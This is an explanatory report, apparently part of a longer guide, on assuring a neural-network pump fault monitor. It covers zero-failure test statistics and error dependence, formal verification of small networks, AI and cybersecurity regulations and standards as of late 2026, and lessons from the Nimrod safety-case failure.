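A clean result is weaker evidence if the company made many attempts. Suppose a network wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy pumps, and so has a 5% chance of passing the test on 3,000 of them. If the company tests 20 such networks, each on different pumps, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who tune a classifier specifically to pass. The assessor should ask how many versions failed before this one.

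The test can also reject a good model. A network that wrongly flags only 0.01% of healthy pumps is ten times better than required, but it still has about a 26% chance of flagging at least one of 3,000 and failing. The company should expect to reject some good models, or plan a larger test that allows a few errors.

Getting 300,000 clean trials is hard, even though the fleet of 10,000 pumps produces that many scores in 30 days. A score counts as a clean trial only if someone knows that it was right, and technicians open only about 27 pumps a day.

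Even with perfect labels, the trials would not be independent, because errors tend to repeat on the same pump. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) uses a model in which λ is the probability that one failure is followed by another. The trials are independent if λ equals the ordinary failure rate, but if λ is 1, any number of trials without a failure provides no more evidence than one.

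Between these extremes, 30 clean days on one pump are worth about 1 + 29 × (1 − λ) independent trials when failures are rare. With λ = 0.9, that is 3.9 trials instead of 30. The table applies this to a month without a single error:

| How errors repeat | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 90% chance of repeating on the same pump the next day | 39,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
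| Every day on the same pump | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Every day on every pump at the same site | 200 | 1 in 67 |

The last row is pessimistic, since pumps at one site do differ. But even the first row is too optimistic about the rest of the year, because all 300,000 scores come from the same month. Scores from June, for example, would provide almost no evidence about frozen pipes, and a weakness in the shared model that appears only in January could still affect the whole fleet.

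Testing is still useful when results are dependent, but the company should spread its tests across sites, seasons, sensor batches and pump types instead of collecting more days of data from the same pumps. It should also keep its claims modest. Adelard concludes that nobody can currently show AI components to be as reliable as conventional technology, so the surrounding system has to tolerate their failures or detect and correct them.

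Some methods combine all the evidence in a case into one confidence score. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom only two had used such a method on a real system and 13 had a negative opinion of the methods. Some said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". The 3/*n* rule is much easier to defend because it bounds one measured error rate under stated assumptions. The pump company should report these bounds separately and not multiply them into a claim that the monitor is "92% safe".

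### What a mathematical proof can add

Tests check individual inputs, while formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a range. For example, it can prove that no change of up to 0.1 in any feature will turn a particular "failing" result into "healthy".

A simple method is to calculate the possible range of each number in the network. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2*a* − *b*), where *a* lies between 1.0 and 1.2 and *b* between 0.5 and 0.7. Its output must lie between 2 × 1.0 − 0.7 = 1.3 and 2 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 1.9. The program repeats this layer by layer until it has a range for the final score. If the whole range is above the alarm threshold, the proof is complete.

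The calculated range is often too wide. If two neurons always output the same number between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but this method gives a range from −1 to 1. Better tools track such relationships and split the problem into cases, usually by whether each neuron's result is positive or cut off at zero. With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so a tool has to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

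In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had five inputs, 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 parameters. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, has since included VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters. However, the tools there check only small changes to individual images. Proofs over wide ranges of inputs remain practical mainly for small networks. Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that formal methods did not scale to the networks used in many industrial applications.

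The pump network is a good candidate for a proof because it has only about 80,000 parameters and 20 or so input features. A useful property to prove would be that the score is above the alarm threshold whenever vibration exceeds a dangerous level, whatever values the other features take within their normal ranges. The proof would also rule out a backdoor in that range of inputs.

Proofs have limits that don't depend on size. Hawkins and colleagues point out that knowing an image classifier tolerates pixel changes below 0.06 does little to show how well it works in rain. The proof also applies to a mathematical description of the network, which may differ from the program on the chip. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used rounding errors to find inputs that networks misclassified despite a verifier's guarantee. The pump company would therefore have to verify the 8-bit network with its actual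 rounding. Even then, the proof could not reveal a loose sensor.

### Laws, standards and guidance in late 2026

Only two of the seven documents below are laws that apply directly to companies. The others matter when a regulator, customer or insurer asks for them.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | Evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, but the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Mainly providers of high-risk systems, with fewer duties for organisations that use them | Risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logs, human oversight, and tests of accuracy, robustness and security |
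| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers of connected products sold in the EU, with fewer duties for importers and distributors | A security risk assessment, a list of software components, test results and a process for fixing vulnerabilities |
| US FDA guidance on planned changes to medical AI | Final since December 2024 | Nobody directly, but a manufacturer must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it | The planned changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their risks |
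| ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles | Published in December 2024 | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator requires it | A safety argument supported by requirements, data, tests and monitoring |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety | Published in January 2024 as a technical report, with no requirements | Nobody | An analysis of how the AI affects safety and which methods can control the risk |
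| ETSI EN 304 223 on AI security | A European standard, dated December 2025 | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator requires it | Threat analysis, an inventory of models and data, security tests and monitoring records |
| Joint principles for AI in operational technology | Published in December 2025 by US, Australian and other government agencies | Nobody; they advise operators of critical infrastructure | A reason for using AI, tests, clear responsibilities, human oversight and a safe way to fail |

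Whether a monitor is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on what it is used for. A system that helps a farmer schedule repairs is unlikely to be high-risk. But the Act classes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk, and its introduction gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. The same monitor could therefore become high-risk if a water utility used it to protect people or equipment. An amendment in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, but a company designing a monitor now should still plan for them, because the pumps may run for fifteen years.

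The Cyber Resilience Act matters more for most of the invented pumps, because it covers connected products whether or not they use AI. Manufacturers already have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. From December 2027, new products will also need security updates throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

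The FDA guidance offers the best approach to updates. Its "predetermined change control plan" lets a manufacturer get approval for specified changes before making them. For example, the maker of a heart monitor could get approval to retrain its model on data from a new sensor, provided the new version passes agreed tests. A change outside the plan may need a new submission. The pump company could make a similar agreement with its customers. This would be faster than renegotiating every update and safer than allowing any change.

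TR 5469 classifies AI by how it is used and whether existing safety methods can cover it. A neural network that controls an emergency stop needs much more evidence than one whose output has no effect on a safety function. The TS 22440 series is intended to turn this approach into requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 has a similar purpose for cars, and Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS supported its development.

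ETSI's standard developed from a British government code of practice and covers the whole life of an AI system, from design to disposal. The joint principles are broader but more relevant to pumps and factories, because they deal with AI connected to physical equipment. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends them as further reading and describes its own edge AI guidance as a baseline, with extra controls where a failure could do severe harm.

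None of these documents sets a maximum error rate for a pump monitor, so a company could have all the required records and still lack a good reason to believe the monitor works at a particular site.

### When a case becomes paperwork

The best-known bad safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe aboard Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, describes what his inquiry found. The aircraft had a safety case, but 40% of its risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that caused the fire. The manufacturer had written it for several hundred thousand pounds. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in it, and few knew it existed.

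Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general were too long, started from the assumption that the equipment was safe, and often served only to satisfy a rule. Auditors checked the process but not whether the argument was right. Safety cases for AI systems could easily repeat these mistakes, since a company can fill in every AMLAS template with test results without checking whether the pumps move water.

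There is also evidence that a safety case can expose problems when a team argues against it. One practitioner told Diemert and colleagues that a team had written safety cases for several releases before it first tried this. The team then found about 25 problems that it had missed while writing the earlier cases, and about 12 of them were hard to fix. This is one person's account, and the researchers recruited participants through professional contacts, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

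Nobody has good evidence that safety cases make systems safer overall. Habli and colleagues call the evidence poor, although two of them helped develop AMLAS. Most of it comes from interviews and descriptions of individual projects. The time spent on a safety case could also have gone into other safety work. Detailed rules for a particular industry might be a better use of that time, but such rules often don't exist yet for small edge devices.

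The critics are right about safety cases written to get approval, but the supporters argue plausibly for using them when people try to find flaws in them. Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommends renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short and involving the people who operate and maintain the equipment.

The case for the pumps could set out the five claims and their evidence in a few pages, with links to the test results. The technicians who answer the alarms should help write it, and someone outside the project should have the time and authority to challenge it. The company can also keep a list of changes the case has caused, such as a repeated test, a delayed release or a site removed from the claim. If that list is still empty after several releases, the case is probably not affecting decisions.
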